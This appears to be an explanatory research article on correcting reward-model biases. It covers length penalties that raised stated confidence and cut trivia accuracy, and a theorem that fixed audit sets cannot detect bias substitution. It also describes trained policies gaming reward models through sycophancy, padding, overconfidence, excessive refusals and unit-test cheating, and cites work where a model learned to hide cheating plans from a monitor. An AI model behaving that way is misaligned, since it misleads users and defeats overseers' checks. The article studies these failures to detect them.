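After training, each policy answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. Each reply contained the policy's best guess and its probability that the guess was right, called its verbalized confidence. The chatbot Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the guess matched the reference answer.

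Two statistics describe how well confidence tracked accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In a sycophancy test, the user questioned an answer, and the researchers counted how often the policy then changed a right answer to a wrong one.

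| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

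Without a penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. At λ = 8, the changes in length, confidence, accuracy, AUROC and calibration error were all statistically significant. At λ = 4, the drop in length was significant, but the evidence for overconfidence was at or near the significance threshold. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four runs.

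Accuracy dropped to 0.41 on average across four runs, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52. Each run used 1,000 questions, so sampling error in a single run's accuracy is only about three points either way. Most of the interval's width must therefore come from differences between the runs, some of which probably lost far more accuracy than others.

Sycophancy did not change consistently with the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model's sycophancy rate was already too high to rise much, but it was only about 60%.

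### Could shorter answers explain the result?

Lamparth and colleagues measure true reward by TriviaQA accuracy and treat confidence as spurious. Confidence rose and accuracy fell, which meets their definition of harmful substitution. The definition requires only that both changes occur, not that the reward model favour confidence. In the Gaussian example, the rise in confidence came entirely from its correlation with length.

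The penalty also did more than remove a reward for length, because at λ = 8 the combined reward favoured shorter answers. Training without the penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because training cut every answer off at 256 tokens. At λ = 4 the answers were about as long as the starting model's, and at λ = 8 they were 22 tokens shorter. The clearest harm appeared only at λ = 8. That penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, may well have been larger than the bias it was supposed to correct. In earlier tests, this reward model's scores had hardly varied with ordinary differences in length, and very long maths solutions had received lower scores.

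A reward for brevity could lower accuracy independently of confidence. A model that used to write a sentence of background before its guess might recall the answer less well if it gave the guess immediately. The MMLU results show that the policy had no general loss of ability, but they can't rule this out because the answers were single letters, which a length penalty cannot shorten. However, a trivia reply that contains only a name and a probability also has little to cut. The published results give answer lengths for UltraFeedback prompts but not for the trivia replies, so they don't show whether the penalty shortened those replies.

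The simplest check would be to instruct the unpenalised policy to answer the trivia questions as briefly as the penalised one does. If its accuracy also fell to about 0.41, brevity would be enough to explain the loss. A second control would keep the length penalty and the KL penalty but drop the reward model's score. If confidence still rose and accuracy fell by the same amounts, the reward model's other preferences would not be responsible. If these changes appeared only when the score was included, that would be much stronger evidence that the policy had switched from exploiting length to exploiting something else.

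Lamparth and colleagues instead propose comparing the reward model's scores for the trained policy's answers to the same prompt and estimating the effect of stated confidence with length held fixed. They expect that effect to be positive but have not measured it. Other evidence supports their expectation. In *One Bias After Another*, this reward model often ranked a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it was followed by a higher numerical confidence.

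*reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, includes a test in which a Skywork reward model gave the more confident answers lower scores, while ArmoRM gave them higher ones. The test used only two pairs of answers, far too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to assume that every reward model favours every form of confidence.

### How much did confidence change?

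The policy's overconfidence, measured as the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, grew from 0.24 without a penalty to 0.43 at λ = 8. About four fifths of this increase came from a 0.15 fall in accuracy, and the rest came from a 0.04 rise in confidence.

The drop in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, because it means that confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were right. Raising every stated probability by a fixed rule, such as adding 0.04, would have left AUROC unchanged, since the answers would keep the same order. A developer could scale the stated probabilities down until their average matched the policy's accuracy, but that would not restore the lost accuracy or make confidence a better guide.

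The averages at λ = 8 are also slightly inconsistent. The reported calibration error is 0.41, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.43, and the error cannot be smaller than the gap when all the figures cover the same replies. Rounding can't account for all of the difference. Replies without a readable probability may have been counted as wrong answers but left out of the calibration figures. That would explain only about two points of the fifteen-point fall in accuracy.

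Refusals could matter more, but Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often. They consider an increase unlikely because the judge compared answers with a reference, and because rescaling confidence would not change accuracy or AUROC. Neither point rules out an increase, since a judge with a reference answer would mark a refusal as wrong. Refusals with a low stated probability would have lowered average confidence, which instead rose, but refusals with no stated probability might not have affected it.

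The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one collection of training prompts. The training prompts were general instructions, whereas the tests of confidence and accuracy used trivia. The formal definition of substitution concerns true reward on the training prompts, but the researchers did not measure the quality of the policies' answers to them. A replication with a larger model would therefore be more informative if people also rated the quality of its answers to general instructions.

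### Which biases move together

A length penalty can make a model's answers sound more confident. Models often hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, which tends to make their answers longer, so favouring short answers also favours answers without hedging. Removing the hedging does not make the model more certain or accurate.

The connection between length and sycophancy is less consistent. Lamparth and colleagues studied it using chatbot responses collected by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). The chatbots were responding to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The analysis covers 14,375 responses from eight chatbots to posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A model judge labelled whether each response endorsed what the poster had done.

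Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the others, with a 95% interval from 108.9 to 140.0, after adjusting for differences between chatbots and between posts. This may be because telling people that they behaved badly usually requires an explanation. A length penalty could therefore make a chatbot more likely to side with the user on questions like these.

The result depends on the measure of sycophancy. The chatbots also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post. Responses were only 15 characters shorter when the verdict cleared the poster, and the interval included zero. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on 72.1% of responses. An abstract by Lamparth and colleagues on the ICML website describes a link that reverses direction when human and model judges disagree. The fuller analysis does not report such a reversal, and neither of its two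 labels came from human raters.

These data show that two features are coupled, but not that one bias replaced another, because the comparison is observational and nobody corrected a reward or trained a policy.

#### When exploiting one bias increases another

In training experiments, length and sycophancy have moved in the same direction. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy to find weaknesses in a reward model and, at the same time, a detector to distinguish exploitative answers from good ones using the reward model's activations. The policy earned reward for a high score and lost some of it when the detector flagged its answer as exploitative.

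They trained this policy on one kind of exploitation at a time, then measured the others. The figures are the percentages of test cases in which the policy showed each behaviour.

| Policy trained to exploit | Sycophancy | Length | Unit tests in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 36.2 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Sycophancy | 72.4 | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| Length | 41.8 | 52.3 | 22.6 |
| Unit tests in coding | 58.7 | 31.4 | 61.3 |

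Training on sycophancy more than quadrupled the exploitation of length, while training on length raised sycophancy by less than six points. Beigi and colleagues also found that answers exploiting length and answers exploiting sycophancy produced very similar activations in the reward model, and they suggest that both kinds of answer imitate surface signs of helpfulness. But training a policy to cheat on unit tests raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, far more than training on length did, even though cheating on tests produced more distinct activations. Some of the spread from one bias to another may therefore reflect a general tendency to seek reward in any available way, rather than a special connection between length and sycophancy.

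Their correction multiplied the reward by a factor that shrank when the detector flagged possible exploitation. The next table compares ordinary training with training that used a detector that had learned from only one kind of exploitation.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 72.4% | 347 |
| Detector trained on sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 |
| Detector trained on length | 42.1% | 162 |

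Correcting either bias reduced the other almost as much as correcting that one directly would have. This result is the opposite of substitution and fits the Gaussian model, in which penalising one feature lowers any other that tends to rise with it.

Sycophancy can belong to either group, depending on the task. In the Reddit data, responses that agree with the user are shorter. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the exploitative answers were padded as well as flattering. To predict how correcting length bias will affect sycophancy, a developer would need to know which pattern holds in the policy's own answers.

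Another experiment found coupling without a reward model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on warmer-sounding conversations in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. According to the summary by Lamparth and colleagues, the warmer models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often, and their responses averaged 734 characters instead of 877. The drop in length fits the Reddit data, where endorsing responses were also shorter. The researchers added warmth and did not correct a bias, so this is a side effect of training for a style, but it shows that sycophancy can rise and accuracy can fall without a penalty on length.

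### Earlier results with more than one explanation

Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement-learning experiments in which changing one part of the reward seemed to cause a problem elsewhere. Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, the answers became shorter and the factuality and completeness scores fell. They interpreted this as competition between goals.

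That explanation is at least as plausible as substitution. All three qualities still earned reward, and a shorter answer has less room to be complete. The evidence for the decline came from the reward models used in training, so it doesn't show whether the answers became worse by an independent standard. The experiment also didn't identify a spurious feature that had increased.

Miao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the GRPO experiment, because they used a fixed length penalty of the same form. They trained policies based on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B with PPO. The penalty did not prevent the policies from exploiting the reward model in another way. Late in training, the penalised policies began to lose more comparisons judged by GPT-4, and Miao and colleagues traced the remaining problem to excessive refusals.

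This counts as substitution only if the penalty made refusals more common. Miao and colleagues showed examples of the refusals but did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty. The reward model may have rewarded refusals all along, in which case the penalty left an existing bias in place. Ordinary over-optimisation could also produce the same late decline.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat could teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating. This differs from bias substitution, in which a policy moves to a different feature, because the model hid the behaviour the penalty targeted.

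### A survey of 30 papers on corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 papers on corrections to reward models and preference training. They looked for evidence from policies trained on the corrected reward, or from answers selected with it. To meet their definition of success, a paper would have to show that true reward rose and that spurious features other than the one being corrected stayed the same.

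| Evidence under a policy | Papers |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but off-target features were not adequately measured | 12 |
| The correction's effect on true reward was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

Three of the five failures come from already published results. Bu and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model whose data they had balanced by length. That policy won 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model before reinforcement learning, which suggests that the correction had removed useful length.

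Singhal and colleagues had tried the same kind of balancing on RLCD, their dialogue dataset. It lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62, so overcorrecting length is unlikely to explain why the resulting policy won just 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one. The balanced reward model was also 6.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences, which may be why the policy got worse.

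The third case is R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO. On a summarization task at β = 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% with one penalty strength and 44% with another. Park and colleagues described the difference as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had a single training run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs.

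The other two failures, of calibration and of the projection method, appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated these corrections with best-of-N selection. Both corrections helped with some reward models. None of the five cases includes the measurements needed to distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

Twelve other papers report that true reward rose, and a few of them also measured something besides quality. Srivastava and colleagues (2026), for example, measured refusals of harmless requests under best-of-N selection. At every value of N, the refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher with their corrected reward model than with the uncorrected one. In a separate test with DPO, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. If the small increase in refusals is real, the correction seems to have succeeded with a minor side effect.

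Results for the same correction can also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues found that ODIN, which separates the length and quality scores, gave better policies than an ordinary reward model when they compared answers of the same length. Bu and colleagues compared policies after the same number of training steps and found no advantage. When Kim and colleagues tried ODIN with another model, the resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected policy. This was also below the 17.0% the model scored before reinforcement learning, so that training run may have failed.

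The remaining thirteen papers provide little evidence on whether correcting one bias produced another. Some report only how well the reward model ranks fixed answers, and others change several things at once. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) did test their sycophancy correction on selected answers and found less sycophancy, but did not measure the quality of those answers.

The survey doesn't show that substitution is common. When a measurement is missing, the correction may have worked cleanly or may have failed in a way that went undetected. The standard is also demanding, since researchers can check only the spurious features they think to list. The most relevant omission is confidence, which none of the 30 papers measured in a trained policy's answers. The choice of quality test also matters, because the length penalty would have appeared harmless if Lamparth and colleagues had tested their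 own policies only on MMLU.

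## Why fixed test sets miss substitution, and which tests show it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on fixed audit data. They test, for example, whether it ranks more pairs correctly than before and no longer relies on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can tell a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the audit data include the true reward of every answer.

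### Four outcomes, one set of audit scores

One example from the Gaussian model is enough to prove this. As before, the reward model's score is length + 0.5 × confidence + quality, true reward is quality alone, β is 0.5, and the correction removes the length term. Suppose the audit answers come from many chatbots, and that length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated across those answers, each with mean zero and variance one.

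| Audit score | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on length | 1 | 0 |
| Reliance on confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of score with true reward | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 73% | 85% |

No measure in this audit got worse. The last row can be calculated from the row above it, because a Gaussian score with correlation ρ to the true reward ranks a fraction ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly.

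Suppose four developers train policies with this reward model, each using a different reference policy from the earlier table of outcomes. These reference policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and with quality. Average confidence before the correction is (0.5 + the length–confidence correlation)/0.5, and true reward is (1 + the length–quality correlation)/0.5.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Average confidence | True reward | Outcome |
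|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 → 1.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Success with a side shift |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 → 1.0 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Overcorrection |

All four developers get the same audit scores because they use the same reward model, correction and audit data. Their outcomes differ because they depend on which features occur together in the reference policy's own answers, and the audit data contain no information about that.

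The four corrected policies also have the same average confidence and the same true reward, so a developer who trained only the corrected policy could not identify the outcome from those two figures either. To see what changed, the developer would need to compare it with a second policy trained on the original score.

The theorem covers every statistic calculated from the audit answers' original scores, corrected scores, true rewards and features. These statistics include results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and the headline accuracy of RewardBench 2. Adding harder pairs or sycophancy questions would not help, because the four developers would still get identical results on the larger test.

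### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that the four outcomes can share one set of audit scores. It doesn't estimate how often real corrections fail, or how often a good audit result precedes a bad policy. The theorem would still be true if a developer had a correction that worked for every reference policy anyone is likely to use.

A fixed test set's failure to show substitution also depends on the audit answers coming from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each answer by exp(score/β), once with the original score and once with the corrected one. The weighted averages then estimate the confidence and true reward of the policy that each score would produce, without training either policy.

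This works poorly when training moves the policy far, because nearly all the weight falls on a few extreme answers. In the substitution example, the KL divergence between the original trained policy and the reference policy is 4.7. For a Gaussian shift of that size, the useful fraction of the sample is about exp(−2 × 4.7), so 100,000 audit answers provide roughly as much information as eight answers from the trained policy.

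*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the same concern about accuracy in general. During policy training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's prompts and answers are different.

A companion theorem states that a developer can always identify the outcome if they have answers from the policies trained on the original and corrected scores, know the true reward of those answers, and have a list of the spurious features. This is true almost by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in true reward and in those features. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows what existing policy tests leave out. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena evaluate a policy's own answers, but they give only an estimate of quality. That estimate cannot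 distinguish a clean success from one with a side shift, or substitution from overcorrection.

### Rankings ignore the size of the scores

Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, as does best-of-N selection, whereas policy training responds to those gaps. This limitation remains even if every developer uses the same reference policy.

Corrections usually change the size of the gaps. In the example above, removing the length term lowers the standard deviation of the audit scores from 1.5 to 1.12. Lamparth and colleagues give a case in which removing the length term raises the standard deviation, from 1.12 to 1.41. In that case, length has half the weight of either confidence or quality and correlates negatively with both, at −0.6 and −0.4, so it partly cancels them. If the reference policy's answers have the same correlations, the corrected score moves the policy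 further than the original score does at the same β.

Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread on the audit data removes the change of scale. In the four-developer example, this means multiplying them by 1.34, which raises true reward after the correction from 2.0 to 2.68 in every case. Both harmful outcomes become improvements, since true reward in those cases was 2.6 before the correction. But the theorem does not depend only on the change of scale. If the correlation between length and quality were 0.5 instead of 0.3, true reward before the correction would be 3.0, and the rescaled correction would still lower it.

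In the substitution example, even a perfect reward model would fail a test at fixed β, because true reward would fall from 2.6 to 2.0. If the policy trained with it had the same KL divergence as the original policy, true reward would reach 3.07, so developers should also compare policies at equal divergence.

Many PPO implementations divide rewards by their standard deviation in the current batch. The effective penalty is then β times that standard deviation, which changes during training, so matching the spread of rewards on audit data does not control the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread during training. The RewardBench 2 benchmark partly addresses reward spread with a test on tied answers that accounts for the size of the gaps between rewards.

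### Two published corrections under best-of-N selection

The gap between audit scores and results also occurs with real reward models. One source is the pooling error described earlier, which attributes differences between prompts, such as a quick factual question and a request for an essay, to length.

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score after subtracting the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1 | 0.18 |
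| Factual question | 200 | 1 | −0.29 |
| Essay | 500 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Essay | 600 | 3 | −0.18 |

Length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same prompt, but the pooled correlation between score and length is 0.97 because the essays are longer and score higher. A straight line through the four points rises by 0.47 for every 100 words. Subtracting this line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it also creates a bias toward shorter answers, which now score 0.47 higher on both prompts. Best-of-N selection and policy training only compare answers to the same prompt, so the new bias affects them, although the old trend didn't.

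Lamparth and colleagues tested two length corrections for this effect. The calibration method of Huang and colleagues subtracts the average score at each length, and the projection from *One Bias After Another* removes a length direction from the activations. A small chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring one, with and without each correction. The test used 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K maths problems that were not used to fit the corrections.

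On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average strength of the pooled length correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average strength within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred the corrected model's picks to the original's.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
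|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the correlation for all three Skywork models and strengthened the AllenAI model's preference for short answers. Only DeBERTa, which started with the strongest bias, ended with a smaller correlation in the same direction.

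On the maths problems the error went the other way. The four newer models had almost no length correlation within problems (−0.02 to +0.03), and calibration gave them a positive one (+0.07 to +0.15). Subtracting a trend can only do that if longer solutions scored lower in the pooled data, probably because hard problems have long solutions and low scores. Calibration then raised the scores of the longer solutions to each problem relative to the shorter ones. AllenAI's model picked a correct solution 67.9% of the time after calibration, down from 71.5%, while the other four changed by at most 0.6 points.

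These results are good evidence that a pooled statistic can obscure what a correction does within prompts, but weaker evidence that within-prompt length correlation explains the outcomes. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the most negative correlation in the table, yet the responses it picked still won slightly more than half the time. The projection brought AllenAI's correlation close to zero, but that model lost more comparisons than any other. A better length statistic would not have revealed that failure.

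There are other reasons for caution. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and the length adjustment is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the length that a model was told to write made its length-controlled win rate vary between 23% and 29%. They used calibration at its standard strength for every reward model, without tuning it. Three of the researchers had worked on the projection, which did better than calibration on four of the five models. They tracked no feature besides length, so the failures could be substitution or overcorrection.

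### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome

Ranking accuracy may still predict a policy's gains even though it cannot guarantee them. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well it does. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same comparisons, after swapping the winner and loser in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

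For each combination, they optimised one policy on the substitute and another on the true reward. The outcome was the first policy's gain in true reward divided by the second's. For example, if the first policy gained one point and the second gained two, the outcome was one half.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO with no KL penalty. Based on Kendall's tau, and ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models also gave the better outcome in about 83% of pairs under best-of-N and 73% under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different outcomes.

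Wen and colleagues then tried to improve the prediction by using test answers from the model they were going to optimise. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-N and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO. These answers came from the policy before optimisation, and training moves it towards answers that it rarely gave at first, so the result need not count against testing on a policy's own answers. Consistent with this, the most predictive test pairs for PPO compared a highly ranked answer with a middling one, while those for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one.

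The experiment probably overstates how well accuracy would predict the effect of a bias correction. Its reward models differed in the amount of random label noise, which lowers accuracy fairly uniformly. A correction changes how much a model relies on particular features, often with little change in accuracy. The "true" reward was also a reward model of the same kind, so any bias toward padding that all ten shared would have counted as quality.

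*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (November 2026) avoids the second problem by using questions with checkable answers. It covers 14 scorers, including a simple length baseline, each choosing among 32 answers per question on five benchmarks. The median Kendall correlation between pairwise accuracy and the quality of the choices was 0.86, equivalent to ordering about 93% of pairs of scorers correctly. However, in 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer did worse than a rule that always chose the answer in the same position, such as the seventh, with the position picked in hindsight. Accuracy can rank reward models in nearly the right order even when many of them are of little use for selecting answers.

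A reward model that scores higher on a fixed test set can produce a weaker fully trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe a comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024), who used four reward models to train the same chatbot with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. This is weak evidence, because the policies' average scores were only 1.2 points apart, each policy came from a single run, and the KL penalty was not the same for all of them.

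### A test that can detect substitution

The test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend compares policies before and after the correction. Put together from their advice, it has six steps.

1. List the spurious features to track before running anything. They suggest at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Formatting, hedging and refusals are sensible additions, and an automated search like the one by Wang and colleagues can suggest others that the reward model favours.
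2. Choose two reference policies from different model families.
3. For each reference policy, run best-of-N selection or a short round of training with the original score, then again with the corrected score. Keep everything else the same.
4. Report the change in each feature's average, the change in true reward, and the standard deviation of the reward scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction. Give the uncertainty for each change.
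5. If true reward did not rise, repeat the test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction.
6. If the correction was fitted to audit data, fit it again on a second set, such as one labelled by people instead of a model, and check whether the outcome changes.

The four-developer example shows why one reference policy is too few. A developer who picked the first policy in the table would report a clean success, while one who picked the third would report harmful substitution. Testing with two policies can still miss a failure that a third would reveal, but developers are less likely to attribute a result to the correction when it is specific to one chatbot.

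Step five distinguishes a correction that is too strong from one that has the wrong target. Suppose the original policy writes answers that average 200 words too long, and the full correction makes them 250 words too short. Half the correction would leave them about 25 words too short. If quality depends on how far answers are from the right length, the full correction lowers true reward and the half correction raises it, so the developer should keep the correction but weaken it. If the penalty mainly removes explanations that users need, true reward falls at every strength.

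But a fall at every correction strength does not prove that the feature was useful in itself. In the overcorrection row of the example, no partial correction helps, even though length has no direct effect on quality.

The GRPO experiment with length penalties is a coarse version of this step. Neither penalty improved trivia accuracy, but a much weaker penalty, which would better suit a reward model with little length bias, remains untested.

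#### Cost and choice of method

Best-of-N selection requires fairly little work, because the developer can use the same answers for both scores. With 500 prompts, 64 answers per prompt and two reference policies, the developer generates 64,000 answers once. Only the selected answers need a quality rating, which means at most 2,000 ratings, plus at most 1,000 for each additional strength of the correction. Training a policy instead requires a separate run for every combination of score, strength and random seed. The seed matters because results varied widely between runs in the GRPO experiment.

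Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training a policy, but it can miss side effects that appear only at a larger KL divergence. Selecting from 64 answers moves the output by a divergence of at most 3.2, compared with 4.7 for the trained policy in the example. Selection also cannot reveal a change in the reward's scale. A developer who intends to train a policy can use best-of-N to discard bad corrections early, but should test the rest with at least a short training run.

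### What the test can miss

The procedure depends on a measure of true reward that does not share the reward model's biases. If a model judge rewards padding or confident wording as much as the reward model does, substitution will look like improvement. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a policy on a checklist that a weak model graded. As training went on, the share of newly credited checklist items that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A test that used the same weak grader would have counted all the newly credited items as progress.

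Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what a chatbot does. A drop in trivia accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of advice on a family dispute. Careful human ratings may be the best available measure for open-ended requests, but human raters have biases too, including a preference for assertive answers. Using two different measures of quality at least shows whether the result depends on which measure is used.

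The test also covers only the features on its list. If length, confidence and sycophancy hold steady and true reward rises, the correction may still have increased an unmeasured behavior, such as inventing quotations. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest the wording "no substitution within the measured panel". A longer list reduces this risk but produces more false alarms. With ten independent features and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to shift by accident. Repeating the run for the flagged features helps, because an accidental shift has only about a 1 in 40 chance of crossing the same threshold again in the same direction.

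The test is still needed when every listed feature is corrected at once. The theorem also applies to joint corrections, because zero reliance on all the listed features in the audit data does not determine how the policy will behave. In the substitution example, removing both length and confidence from the score keeps average confidence at zero, but true reward still falls to 2.0 at the same β, for the scale-related reason given earlier.

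### Hedging across several reward models

Some methods don't require choosing a feature to correct. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to do well under the worst case in a set of plausible reward functions. The policy then gains little from a feature that only some of those functions reward.

In the Gaussian model, suppose a developer has two candidate rewards, quality + 0.5 × confidence and quality − 0.5 × confidence, with confidence and quality uncorrelated. Raising average confidence lowers the second reward and reducing it lowers the first, so the policy that does best in the worst case leaves average confidence at zero and raises only quality. If the candidates instead give confidence weights of 0.3 and 0.7, both reward it. The worst case is then the candidate with the weight of 0.3, and at β = 0.5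 average confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. Optimizing for the worst case therefore keeps a bias that all the candidates share, but only at the smallest weight any of them gives it.

The same caution can reduce quality. If one candidate reward function gives no credit for thoroughness, a policy trained for the worst case gains little reward for being thorough, even when users want it. The result therefore depends on which reward functions the developer includes. Lamparth and colleagues list this method among those whose published results do not isolate the effect on true reward, and those results don't include measurements of other features either.

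Reward-model ensembles are a simpler form of the same idea. The developer trains several reward models and uses their average, median or lowest score. If one model out of five gives an absurd answer a score of 3 and the others give it 0, the lowest score is 0 and the policy gains nothing from the one model's error. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Under best-of-N selection, a model judge rated the answers chosen by ensembles significantly better than those chosen by single reward models. But when all the members shared a preference, such as one for longer summaries, the ensemble had it too.

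That pattern would be expected from how spurious features enter preference data. Training the same kind of model several times averages out errors specific to one run, but a correlation throughout the dataset biases every member in the same direction. Members trained on different datasets, or on labels from different raters, would share fewer biases. The published ensemble results do not include changes in confidence, sycophancy or formatting relative to a single reward model, so the before-and-after test is still needed to show whether ensembles also shift a policy towards other features.
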